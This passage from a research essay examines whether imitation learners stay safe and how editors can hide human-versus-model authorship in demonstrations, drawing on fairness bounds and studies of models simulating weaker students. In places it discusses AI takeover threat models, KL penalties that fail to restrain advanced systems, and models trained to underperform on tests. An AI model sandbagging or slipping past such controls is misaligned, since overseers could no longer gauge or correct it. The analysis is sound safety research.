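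Cohen and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability is also bounded above when the paper's imitator acts. This kind of guarantee cannot distinguish slow stacking from a dangerous accident, because the person does neither.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion can hold even if the imitator is distinguishable from a person, as long as the differences do not include seizing control. A robot that drops its blocks, for example, is easy to identify but harmless. An inability to match people is unlikely to cause an imitator to seize control, so their argument is still plausible for a less able learner, but it no longer guarantees the conclusion.

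A learner that is more able than the human is a harder case. Matthew Barnett, responding to Cohen and Hutter in April 2024, objected that no human has ever taken control of humanity because no human has been able to, so we have no record of what people would do with that ability. He agreed that imitation is probably safe, but his reason was that he doubted it would give AI systems such powers.

Vasco Grilo replied that most people stop seeking more wealth and power beyond some point, and that a good imitator would share this disposition. He added that people tend to gain power gradually, so an imitator that gained it suddenly would not be behaving like a person. Barnett answered that the gradual pace again reflects what people can do more than what they want.

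Barnett's distinction matters because an imitator learns from what people did in the situations they were in. If greater ability takes the imitator into situations that no demonstrator has faced, it may not act as people would, even if it was indistinguishable from them before. Grilo's reply makes a takeover less likely, but it assumes the imitator has learned the disposition behind people's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

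David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* describes how an imitator could learn the wrong thing. An imitator of human decisions will probably learn something like human planning, but perhaps not exactly. If people plan only a limited number of steps ahead, the imitator might learn to plan without that limit. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should also be able to distinguish human planning from optimal planning, and that even very thorough human work is far from optimal in the relevant sense.

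Their reply is convincing as long as the demonstrations show human limits. Masking could weaken it, because an editor who corrects people's errors removes some of the evidence that the planner was limited. But corrected human work would still be far from optimal, so the effect is probably small.

Christiano's own fallback for unequal abilities is to maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. Developers commonly restrain such training with a penalty for moving away from an imitator, measured by KL(system ‖ imitator). Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced system when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person.

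If the imitator has seen too few examples to rule out an act that the trusted person would never commit, the penalty could be too small to prevent it, however trustworthy the person is. Suppose the imitator gives the act a probability of one in a thousand. A system that always commits it then incurs a penalty of only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. For comparison, the penalty for the robot that always drops its blocks is 3 nats, measured against the person.

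## Theory: how much of a demonstration masking has to change

A demonstrator who hides abilities that the learner lacks can only do worse than usual. An editor who masks finished episodes can also turn wrong answers into right ones. The minimum share of answers the editor must change depends on the gap between the two authors' success rates. Whether those changes spoil the demonstration depends on what it is supposed to teach.

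### The minimum for one item

Suppose people answer an item correctly with probability p and a model does so with probability q. After masking, both must be right with the same probability r, or the success rate is still a tell. If 90 of 100 human answers were right before masking and 60 are right afterwards, the editor must have changed at least 30 of them. In general, the editor changes at least a share |p − r| of the human answers and |q − r| of the model's. Going from p to q by way of r cannot be shorter than going directly, so

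$$|p-r|+|q-r|\ \ge\ |p-q|$$

The shares of answers altered, added over the two authors, therefore come to at least |p − q|. In the invented 20-item test, people have a 0.9 chance on each of the first ten items and 0.6 on the rest, and the model has the reverse. The minimum is 30% on every item. For one of the first ten items, the editor has these choices, among others:

| Success rate after masking | Human answers altered | Model answers altered | Sum |
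|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Any target between the two success rates keeps the number of changes at the minimum. With a target of 0.9, every change would correct a wrong answer. The editor would make three corrections per paper on average, raising each author's average score from 15 to 18. But the corrected human papers would contain knowledge their authors did not have, which could teach a learner without that knowledge to guess.

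Masking usually has to change more of a demonstration than matching the success rates requires, because the wrong answers still contain signs of whether a human or a model wrote them, such as a dropped digit or an invented reference.

### Whole papers

A distinguisher sees the whole paper, so the editor has to match entire patterns of answers. The overlap coefficient measures how alike two authors are on one item:

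$$c=\sqrt{pq}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}$$

The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how much two probability distributions overlap. For a single item, it is 1 if the human and the model are equally likely to succeed, and 0 if one always succeeds and the other always fails. For success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, it is about 0.935. If the answers are independent, the coefficients of the items multiply, so a test of 20 such items has a coefficient of 0.935²⁰, or about 0.26.

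The overlap sets limits on the total variation distance between the two authors' papers. Smirnov (2026), in *TV between Bernoulli products, up to constants*, proves the upper limit, and Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give both:

$$1-c^{n}\ \le\ \mathrm{TV}\ \le\ \sqrt{1-c^{2n}}$$

The lower limit has a short proof. If we take the smaller of the two authors' probabilities for each pattern of answers, these add up to 1 − TV. Each is at most the square root of the product of the two probabilities, and those square roots add up to cⁿ, so 1 − TV is at most cⁿ.

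For the 20-item test, the distance must lie between 0.74 and 0.97, and the exact figure given earlier, 0.89, falls within that range. The distance is easy to calculate exactly here because only the difference between the two halves of the test matters, but Avital and colleagues note that exact calculation is very hard in general, even for right-or-wrong answers.

A theorem in *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (2024) shows that turning one distribution into another requires changing at least a share of cases equal to this distance, and that some method changes no more than that. If the editor rewrites human papers to match the model's, at least 74% of them must change somewhere, or 89% going by the exact distance. If the editor changes both authors' papers, the percentages changed in each set must add up to at least that much. With 60 such items instead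 of 20, the minimum would be 98%.

An editor who changes each item independently alters even more papers. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) gives the formula for this case, which here is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9% of papers. The method that alters fewer papers leaves 11% untouched but does not reduce the total number of changed answers. The average across all papers is still at least six, so the altered papers need an average of at least 6.7 changes each.

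Partial masking requires proportionally less change. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) describes random repair, which either alters a record fully or leaves it alone, chosen at random for each record. If the editor fully repairs two thirds of the papers, one third of the original distance remains, or about 0.3, which is the distance for an unmasked test with just one item from each half.

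### The same bound in research on fairness

The one-item bound is already known from a different problem, which is how to make a program's decisions about people independent of a group they belong to, such as men or women. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) shows that if a program predicts a yes-or-no outcome and predicts "yes" equally often in two groups, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates of "yes". At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half that difference or more.

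The theorem assumes two groups, a yes-or-no outcome and exactly equal rates of "yes" predictions. It holds for any algorithm and any amount of data. Zhao and Gordon do not discuss who wrote a text, so applying the theorem to authorship is an inference. The two groups become the two authors, the true outcome is whether the original answer was right, and the prediction is whether the masked answer is right. An error is then an answer that masking changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The inference is safe because the proof is the same comparison of distances as above, and the proof holds even if the editor knows who wrote each paper.

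If the authors only have to be approximately equal, the minimum falls by the remaining gap. For example, if the editor leaves them 10 percentage points apart on an item, the minimum falls from 30% to 20%.

In practice, trained networks make more errors than the theoretical minimum. In census data from 1994, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. Zhao and Gordon trained one network to predict whether a person did, and a second to predict the person's sex from the first network's internal representation. With a moderate penalty on the first network for revealing sex, the gap between men and women in "yes" predictions fell from 18.9 percentage points to 3.2, while the sum of the error rates for the two groups rose from 27.5% to 29.5%. A penalty ten times as large reduced the gap by only another 0.4 points, to 2.8, but raised the sum of the error rates to 36.0%.

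Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, restate the bound for groups in which an outcome, such as a disease, is not equally common, and add that the whole loss can fall on one group. They also show that when the rates of the outcome change, a representation that once hid the group can start to reveal it. Masking tuned to one model's error rates could likewise fail for its successor.

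### How much information survives

The loss from masking can also be stated in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculate how much information about an outcome a representation can retain if it contains none about the group. Their result assumes that the original data fully determine both the outcome and the group. This may be nearly true of authorship in long episodes.

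If people and models each write half the papers, whether an answer on the 20-item test is right carries 0.81 bits of information. By this formula, hiding the author completely removes at least 0.3 of those bits, leaving at most 0.51. An editor who instead keeps all the information about which answers were right reveals at least 0.09 bits about the author on each item, and the evidence grows with the number of items.

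*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) considers data that must serve many purposes, so the aim is to remove information about the group and keep as much of everything else as possible. Perfect erasure can keep at most the information that remains in the data once the group is known. In the paper's example, each group has two equally likely records, and the groups have no records in common. A record then carries two bits, one of which identifies the group, and perfect erasure can keep the other. The theorem assumes that the set of possible records is finite and that no record could come from both groups. The second assumption fails for the 20-item test, where either author can produce any pattern, but it may be roughly true of long texts.

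The limit is reachable when the groups' distributions are rearrangements of each other, as the human's and the model's are on the 20-item test. Swapping the first ten answers with the last ten in every model paper would make the model's papers statistically identical to the human ones. No information would be lost, since anyone who knew about the swap could undo it. But the papers would be worthless as demonstrations, because the answer to question 1 would appear under question 11. A theorem about the quantity of information can therefore show that masking must lose some of it, but not that the rest is worth learning from.

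### When the lesson does not need the altered part

The bounds give every altered answer the same weight, but a lesson may not depend on the answers that are altered. Suppose a customer questions a restaurant bill, and a waiter has to explain that three mains at £14 and two desserts at £9 come to £60. People write £50 in 10 of every 100 episodes, and a model does so in 1 of every 100. Hiding the difference requires changing at least nine episodes in 100, for instance by correcting nine of the ten human slips.

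If the episodes are meant to teach tact, changing the sum is harmless, because the way the waiter treats someone who feels overcharged does not depend on whether the sum is 50 or 60. The editor only has to make sure that no later line refers to the slip, such as a correction from the customer or an apology from the waiter.

Now suppose the episodes are meant to teach the learner people's habit of checking their work. In each one, the waiter writes £50, adds the bill up again, gets £60 and corrects the figure. If the editor corrects the first figure in nine of the ten episodes, the waiter's check in those nine confirms a sum that was already right. The learner then sees ten checks, only one of which finds an error, and it might reasonably learn that checking is a waste of time.

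The editor could instead add nine slips, with their repairs, to the model's episodes. This hides the author equally well and keeps every human example, but the learner would imitate the slips along with the repairs. A selective score like the one Taylor proposed could keep the learner from imitating the slips, but the added repairs would still be the editor's idea of how an author notices a mistake.

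An experiment on mathematical reasoning supports the distinction. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,618 worked solutions by another model, and then on damaged versions of them. These are the average scores on four mathematics tests:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
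| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5% |

The deleted steps included the places where the author backtracked or checked a result. Training without these steps made the model worse than before, even though every remaining solution was correct. Wrong digits did much less harm as long as some digits were right.

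Training on correct solutions added 9.6 points, and wrong final answers removed a third of that gain, so Li, Cao and colleagues understate the effect of wrong content when they call it minimal. The student model could also already do arithmetic before training. False sums would probably do more harm to a model still learning it.

### Selecting episodes instead of altering them

An editor can discard the episodes that reveal their author and leave the rest unchanged. If each episode contains one item, the simplest rule is to keep only correct answers. On the 20-item test, this discards 10% of an author's answers on their ten strong items and 40% on the other ten.

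Correctness then no longer helps identify the author, but topic does, because 60% of the surviving human episodes concern the first ten items, compared with 40% of the model's. To remove this difference, the editor also has to discard successful episodes until both authors have the same number on each item. This leaves 60% of the original episodes, none of which show a failure. The rule is useless if an episode is a whole paper of 20 items, because hardly any paper gets every item right.

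Another rule keeps only items on which people and the model do equally well. The 20-item test has no such items, but real tests do. Based on Zeinfeld and colleagues' results, the rule would keep 12 of the 22 chemistry items and 30 of the 40 entrance exam items. But it would discard the items on which people do better, and those are where a model has most to learn from people. Small undetected gaps also accumulate across items. If people succeed 80% of the time and a model 78%, the distance is 0.02 on one item and about 0.19 over 100 independent ones.

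The editor can also select whole papers, including imperfect ones, so that the two authors' papers have exactly the same distribution. A and B are again the numbers right in the first and second halves. The editor keeps every human paper with A no larger than B, and keeps each of the others with a probability of one over its likelihood ratio, which is 6 to the power A − B. A typical human paper, with nine right in the first half and six in the second, has a 1 in 216 chance of being kept. The editor applies the same rule to the model's papers with A and B swapped.

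Of each author's papers, 11% survive (1 minus the distance of 0.89). The surviving papers are genuine and together contain no evidence of authorship, but the human ones mostly come from days when people did unusually badly at what they are good at. Zhao and Gordon suggest a gentler variant for future work, which weights the training examples to balance the groups' rates. Weighting discards nothing outright, but a typical human paper would count for very little.

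### Hiding only what correctness leaves over

An editor could also keep right answers right and wrong answers wrong, and hide only the remaining differences, so that people's right answers look like the model's right answers, and likewise for wrong answers. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) describes a repair like this, which changes records as little as possible while making them independent of group membership among people who share some other characteristic.

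Parikh and colleagues compared full concealment with this weaker aim of concealing the group only among people with the same outcome. In one test, they used a Dutch dataset from which they had removed half the positive cases in one group. An ordinary classifier predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.90, and a probe identified the group from the classifier's internal representation with an AUC of 0.77. Full concealment lowered the probe's AUC to 0.52 but also lowered the classifier's to 0.71. The weaker form kept the classifier's AUC at 0.89, while the probe's was 0.56 among people with the same outcome and 0.68 overall.

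After this kind of masking, the success rate is the only remaining clue to authorship. The masking would therefore hide nothing on the 20-item test, which records only right and wrong answers. It suits specialists and strong models that succeed about equally often on every item and differ mainly in how they write and how they fail.

Masking also removes useful information from the wrong answers. Parikh and colleagues warn that if one group's patients are more severely ill, making all patients with the disease look alike hides the severity. Similarly, if people's errors are mostly slips and a model's are mostly fabrications, the editor has to turn some slips into fabrications or some fabrications into slips. A learner could then no longer tell which errors call for more care and which call for admitting ignorance.

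### Fooling a distinguisher of limited power

The bounds assume the best possible distinguisher, and a weaker one can be fooled with less masking. On the 20-item test, a distinguisher given only the total score can't tell the two authors apart even without masking, because their totals have the same distribution.

Researchers who remove concepts such as gender from a model's internal representations often settle for fooling linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. Giving the groups the same average representation is enough to do this. Suppose two authors answer the same two items, and each author gets each item right half the time. One always gets both right or both wrong, while the other always gets exactly one right. Their averages are identical, so a linear classifier learns nothing, yet anyone who compares the two answers can identify the author every time.

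This weakness also appears in practice. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear predictors can still recover a concept after linear erasure. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) extends this criticism to existing methods more generally and offers a stronger method. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives a method with guarantees against nonlinear classifiers, but the guarantees depend on conditions on the whole population that a finite sample may not satisfy. In Parikh and colleagues' tests, no method removed all trace of the group.

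Even if today's classifiers can't distinguish human from model authorship after masking, the learner may still be able to, since it is itself a large nonlinear network. Developers may also reuse the same episodes to train a more capable successor.

### Blinding the learner

The last option leaves the episodes unchanged and removes authorship from the learner's internal representation. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes concept ablation fine-tuning, which deletes the directions that represent a chosen concept from a model's activations during training. If this removed all information about authorship, the learner could not learn one behaviour for human steps and another for its own.

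Zhao and Gordon's theorem applies almost directly here, because it is about decisions based on a representation. Suppose 10% of steps need correcting in human episodes and 40% in the learner's own. A learner with no information about the author would have to correct steps equally often in both. Its rates of wrong decisions in the two kinds of episode, counting both missed and needless corrections, would then add up to at least 30%. Because errors are evidence of who made them, a learner that cannot distinguish the authors at all must also be partly unable to tell which steps are wrong. A learner that had studied the unedited bills could still fail to notice that its own sum was wrong.

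The method proposed in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* avoids part of this problem. It blocks the training update that would link a concept to the task, but leaves the concept available to the model. The model could still detect and correct a wrong sum. However, blocking the update would not remove a difference in behaviour that the model acquired before this training.

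## Experiments on making a model perform like a less able person

An editor who wants to hide whether a human or a model wrote an episode can add human errors to the model's episodes and leave the human ones unchanged. The fullest evidence on whether this can work comes from education, where researchers use language models as simulated students to train teachers and try out exam questions. A simulated student has to make the mistakes a real student would make, and researchers can check this against real students' answers.

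### The competence paradox

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, use the term "competence paradox" for the basic difficulty of making a broadly capable model behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. They argue that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge still shapes what it says when it plays a novice.

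Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for a simulated student. For example, a pupil might always subtract the smaller digit in each column from the larger, and so think that 82 − 25 is 63.

- The simulator must make the error wherever the misconception applies. It should answer 47 to 71 − 38, for example.
- Its mistakes and explanations must follow from what the pupil is supposed to know, and stay the same on equivalent problems and throughout a conversation.
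- Everywhere else, it must perform at the pupil's assumed level. It should get 86 − 25 right, without expert shortcuts and without random wrong answers.

The paper offers an argument and a framework but no experiment. The word "cannot" may be too strong, since further training can change what a model knows. But if a simulator failed any of these requirements, a distinguisher could use that failure as a sign of model authorship, even if the simulator's total score exactly matched a human's.

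### Asking a model to act like a pupil

The simplest method is to describe the student in the prompt. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) collected 71,789 answers to reading comprehension questions from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. They then told six language models to answer the questions as a typical fifth-grader would, and added that the student "may not always answer correctly". The pupils in the comparison group got 68.7% right, while the models got 95.6% to 98.5%.

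Stronger models were less faithful. GPT-4o-mini got 95.8% right and the newer GPT-5.4 got 97.4%. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite got 97.2% and the more capable Gemini-3.7-Flash got 98.5%.

Balog and Bakken also compared the distributions of total scores using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when distributions are identical. The divergence from the comparison group was 0.006 for pupils from other classes and 0.634 to 0.773 for the models. Random guessing got only 37.8% of the answers right, but its divergence was 0.518, lower than any model's. The models' scores clustered near the top, while the guessers' scores varied more. Some clustering was to be expected because every simulated pupil got the same instruction.

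Telling a model how often to fail did not work reliably. When Balog and Bakken asked models to get about two in three answers right, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy hardly changed, while Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's came within about 7 percentage points of the pupils' average.

An earlier test found the same unevenness in more subjects and age groups. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave 11 models 489 multiple-choice questions for grades 4, 8 and 12 from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US testing programme. They placed each model on the students' ability scale, where the average student is at the 50th percentile, and then told it to answer as an average student of the grade.

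This instruction lowered Llama-3.1-70B only from the 99.6th percentile to the 97.6th on fourth-grade mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B fell from the 98th percentile to the 5th on fourth-grade reading, about where random guessing would put it. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from the 95th percentile to the 99th on twelfth-grade mathematics. No combination of model and prompt matched the average student across all grades and both subjects. These models are old by late 2026, but the Norwegian results give no reason to think that greater capability alone has solved the problem.

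### Competence leakage

A model can simulate a less able person well at first but later show knowledge or skill beyond that person's. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) calls this competence leakage. The study examined 130 conversations in which teachers practised their skills with simulated children, who produced 3,339 utterances. Each simulated child had a written profile of what it knew, what it misunderstood and how it reasoned.

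The researchers classified the violations of the profile that human reviewers had found. In the subtraction scenario, 66.9% of these violations showed knowledge the child should not have had, compared with 55.4% in a science scenario and 36.5% in an addition scenario. Another 8% to 12% showed the wrong kind of self-awareness, such as a child recognising its own misconception. All 130 conversations were chosen because they contained at least one violation, so they can't be used to estimate how often leakage happens.

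Xu and colleagues then recreated cases of leakage from the subtraction and science scenarios. GPT-5.3-chat violated the subtraction profile again 61.7% of the time when they gave it only the teacher's last question, and 88.3% of the time when they replayed the whole conversation first. In the science scenario, the rate rose from 21.6% to 37.3%. A simulator could therefore pass a test of isolated questions but still leak in longer conversations, where concealment matters most.

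More capable models generally repeated the violations less often, which seems to conflict with the Norwegian results. A likely reason for the difference is that these profiles spelled out what the child could not do, whereas a model told to act as "a typical fifth-grader" has to work that out itself. Stronger models may be better at following an explicit list of limits without being better at guessing what the limits are. The comparison also somewhat favours the other models, because GPT-5.3-chat had produced all the original failures. More reasoning did not reliably help, and GPT-5.5 violated the profiles slightly more often in conversation when it reasoned at length.

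### Why random errors are a tell

An editor could make some of a model's right answers wrong at random instead of asking the model to act less able. Balog and Bakken tried this with Llama, changing about 29% of its right answers to bring its average down to the pupils'. They also tried limiting the model's memory. In one version, the model noted four facts from the text, lost access to the text, and answered every question from its notes. In the other, it noted two facts for each question. The table compares the results for Llama. The last column shows how well the order of difficulty matched the comparison group's.

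| Source of answers | Gap from pupils' average (percentage points) | Divergence in total scores | Rank correlation of item difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils from other classes | 2.6 | 0.006 | 0.85 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.518 | 0.32 |
| Llama as a fifth-grader | 27.9 | 0.679 | 0.18 |
| The same, with random errors added | 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.07 |
| Llama with four facts per text | 3.7 | 0.093 | 0.30 |
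| Llama with two facts per question | 23.8 | 0.475 | 0.30 |

Random errors corrected the average score and most of the difference in spread, but they weakened the already poor match in difficulty because they affect easy and hard questions equally. The four-fact limit also did much more to correct how many questions the model missed than which ones. Its rank correlation was no higher than that of random guessing. Guessing probably scores 0.32 because true-or-false questions are easier to guess than sets of checkboxes, which pupils also found hardest.

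On the invented 20-item test, the person's success rate is 0.9 on the first ten items and 0.6 on the rest. If a model would get every item right and an editor spoils a quarter of its answers at random, the model and the person both average 15 correct answers. But the person averages 6 Guttman errors and the edited model about 19. A typical edited set of answers gives 1.4 nats of evidence that a model wrote it, or odds of about 4 to 1. Five such sets by the same author give odds of about 1,200 to 1.

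An editor who knows the human success rates can do better by spoiling 10% of the answers on the first ten items and 40% on the rest. In the invented test this hides the author completely, but only because the person's errors there are independent of one another. Real errors are often correlated. Suppose 20% of pupils always subtract the smaller digit from the larger, the others never do, and a test has five subtractions that require borrowing. If pupils make no other mistakes, each one gets all five wrong or all five right. If the editor spoils each answer independently with a probability of 20%, every item has the right success rate, but 67% of the edited papers have between one and four errors, and no pupil's paper does.

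### Listing the missing skills

Related errors can come from a shared cause, such as a skill the student lacks. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, applied this idea to 15 fraction-subtraction problems that 536 middle-school students had done. They divided the subject into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, and gave each simulated student one of the 32 possible profiles of mastered and unmastered skills.

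Without a profile, the item difficulties from Gemini 3.0 Flash, in its reasoning mode, had a rank correlation of 0.24 with those from the real students. Giving each simulated student a random profile raised this to 0.86, and using the profiles in their real proportions raised it to 0.90. This was the best case among eight model settings. The proportions came from the same 536 students, so 0.90 is an upper limit on what such information can add. The test is also old and public, so the models may have seen it in training.

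The profiles worked best with capable models. Qwen 3.5 27B reached only about the average student's level even when its profile listed every skill as mastered, and the profiles did not make its item difficulties match the students' more closely. A strong model given an explicit list of limits can therefore imitate a less able person better than a weak model can, at least on a short test whose skills experts have already mapped.

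Whole papers still differed from those of the real students. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only 5 patterns of right and wrong answers without profiles and 133 with random ones, compared with 267 from the real students. With realistic proportions it produced 56, and a single pattern made up 33% of the papers. No pattern made up more than 10.3% of the students' papers, so the total variation distance between the two sets is at least 0.23. Zhou and colleagues point out that a list of five skills leaves out skills that only one or two items require.

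A coarser description of the student can also recover much of the order of difficulty. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, had open models simulate classrooms of students at four achievement levels answering 631 NAEP mathematics questions. The correlation between simulated and real success rates reached 0.75 to 0.82, depending on the grade. Gemma models predicted difficulty better than Llama and Qwen models that were stronger at mathematics. But being weaker at mathematics was not enough, since Llama-3-8B answered only 81% of the questions correctly and its correlations were about 0.4. These correlations are based on the average of a simulated class, which can be realistic even if no simulated student answers like a real one.

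### Training on human records

Training can teach a model errors that nobody has listed. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulators of 60 real people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. For each subject, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the pooled records of many people. They then trained a separate copy on each person's records, about 1,000 for a chess player and 153 for a mathematics student.

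On new chess positions, the simulators chose the player's actual move 51.5% of the time, compared with 45.4% for Maia-2, the chess model that receives players' ratings, and 23.2% for GPT-5.4, which was given a description of the player and recent games. In mathematics, the simulators picked the student's actual option 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.2% for GPT-5.4. With 66 test answers for each of 15 students, this gap amounts to about 26 answers and could be due to chance.

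Training therefore had a clear advantage in chess, where each player had left many records, but perhaps none in mathematics. These scores also count right answers, so a simulator can score well without reproducing many errors. The English test measured errors more directly, by comparing how often and in what ways the simulator and the learner went wrong. The trained simulators scored 0.56 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.51.

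Chess has the longest record of this kind of work. The original Maia, from 2020, used a separate network for each range of ratings, and Maia-2 combined them into one. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) describes as the most accurate current predictor of human moves. On 884,049 positions from online games, Maia-3 predicted the player's move 57.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original. Unlike its predecessors, Maia-3 also receives the preceding positions, which can reveal a player's plan.

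Even a perfect model of people would score well below 100% on move accuracy, because players with the same rating choose different moves. The measure can also favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose 60% of players find the best move in a position and 40% make the same blunder. A model that always plays the most likely move matches people 60% of the time and never blunders. A model that blunders as often as people do matches them only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), although its choices are statistically identical to theirs. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) similarly criticises move accuracy for not capturing the natural variability of human decisions. For masking, a model should draw moves from its predicted probabilities, even though this lowers its accuracy.

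That still produces an average player rather than a particular one. Monroe and colleagues mention earlier research that reliably identified individual players from a few of their games. A model that makes each move like a different typical player could lack a real person's consistent habits. This is the reason to train on individuals, as Yang and colleagues did.

### Errors made for show

People believe some of their errors. A pupil who thinks that 82 − 25 is 63 will use 63 in the next step, give the same answer tomorrow and may defend it, as participants in Studdiford and Lupyan's study defended their mistakes. A deliberate error, like those Turing imagined, isn't backed by a belief that would lead to this consistency.

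Suppose a shop has 82 boxes, sells 25 and wants to restock to 100. Someone who believes 63 are left orders 37. A model imitating that mistake may write 63 but order 43, because it has calculated that 57 are left. A distinguisher that checks each number separately could miss this, but one that compares the steps would detect that the order wasn't based on the wrong answer.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested for belief by correcting simulated students. They told seven models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer. The model then got feedback that addressed the misconception behind the answer, feedback about a different misconception, or only a remark that the answer was wrong. If F is the share of cases in which the model switched to the right answer, the score is

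$$\text{SFS} = F_{\text{relevant}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(F_{\text{irrelevant}} + F_{\text{generic}})$$

A student who changes the answer only after a relevant correction would score near 1. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer after 96% of relevant corrections, 94% of irrelevant ones and 93% of generic ones, which gives a score of about 0.02. The Llama models scored slightly higher, at up to 0.14. Several models could explain the misconception coherently before they were corrected, but dropped it at the first objection.

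The test was demanding because the prompt gave the wrong answer without naming the misconception. The models switched answers after any objection, as a person might after a slip. Someone who has dropped a digit, for example, needs only to hear "check that again". The models therefore imitated carelessness fairly well, but not a misconception. Inserted slips may be easier to pass off as human than inserted misunderstandings, which helps an editor if the human demonstrators are specialists who mostly make slips.

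Training can make a model keep a wrong answer. Do and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of students who changed their answers only after relevant feedback, and its score rose by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.250 on a second set. GPT-4o-mini had written the examples, so the model learned how the researchers thought a student should react, which may differ from how students actually react. StudentSim, by contrast, trained its simulators on tutoring records in which the response after guidance was always correct, and they gave the right answer after guidance in 92% of the mathematics cases.

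Training on real human errors does not necessarily remove the knowledge that would prevent them, as the retraining of Maia-2's output layer showed. Jiao and colleagues also checked whether Maia-2's internal activity still represented 172 facts about the board, such as threats to particular pieces, when it played at low ratings. Simple classifiers identified these facts from the internal activity with about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed between the weakest and strongest settings. When the researchers strengthened internal features linked to the relevant facts, the model found the best move in 43% of the positions at the lowest ratings, up from 14%.

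This shows that human-looking errors are poor evidence of ignorance, even when they come from training on real games. Maia-2 may still err the way people do, since a weak player may also see a threat and fail to act on it.

### What a learner gets from inserted errors

Suppose an editor introduces random errors into a quarter of a model's sums, and a learner trains on the result. If the learner samples its answers from the probabilities it has learned, it gets a quarter of its sums wrong, easy ones as often as hard ones. If it always gives the most likely answer, it makes none of these errors, because the right answer is still the most likely. Its episodes then lack the errors in its training episodes, so they again show the difference the editor tried to hide.

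Models learn consistent errors more easily. If an author has twice made the mistake of subtracting the smaller digit from the larger, the next answer will most likely contain the same error. The more faithfully an editor imitates a human misconception, the more readily a model trained on the text will continue it. The model may keep the correct method but learn to abandon it after work that looks weak. Karvonen's chess model seemed to do something similar when it played worse after random opening moves.

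The damage can also spread beyond the inserted errors. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Sonkar and colleagues on a "Student Data Paradox," in which training a model on students' errors makes it better at simulating misconceptions but worse at reasoning in general. An editor could limit this by inserting few errors, but the number needed for concealment depends on how often people fail, which the editor cannot choose.

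Errors made for show can instead teach the learner that written steps need not agree with the calculation behind an action. In the shop example, the author writes that 63 boxes are left but orders as if there were 57. Changing the order to 37 makes the error convincing, but teaches the learner to order the wrong number of boxes.

Developers may also misjudge what the learner can do. Jiao and colleagues warn that an overseer who relies on a model's outputs can underestimate its abilities, and they mention models that researchers have prompted or trained to underperform in tests. A learner that copies inserted errors but could still avoid them has learned to perform below its ability. It may do better when the context no longer suggests a weak author.

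## Experiments on rewriting human demonstrations to fit the model

An editor can change the human episodes until they contain only what the model could have produced, instead of adding human errors to the model's episodes. Developers already make such edits for other reasons, either to stop models from inventing facts or to keep training on one subject from damaging a model's other abilities. Their experiments show how removing a person's extra knowledge or replacing the person's wording affects what a model learns.

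### Copying someone who knows more or less

Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher, gives a theoretical reason for such edits in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. A demonstrator acts on what they know, and the learner copies the actions without the knowledge behind them. Suppose a person knows the answers to 90 questions in 100 and asks for help with the other 10. A perfect imitator also asks for help 10 times. If it knows only 60 of the answers, it has to guess at least 30 times, and it states its guesses as confidently as the person stated facts.

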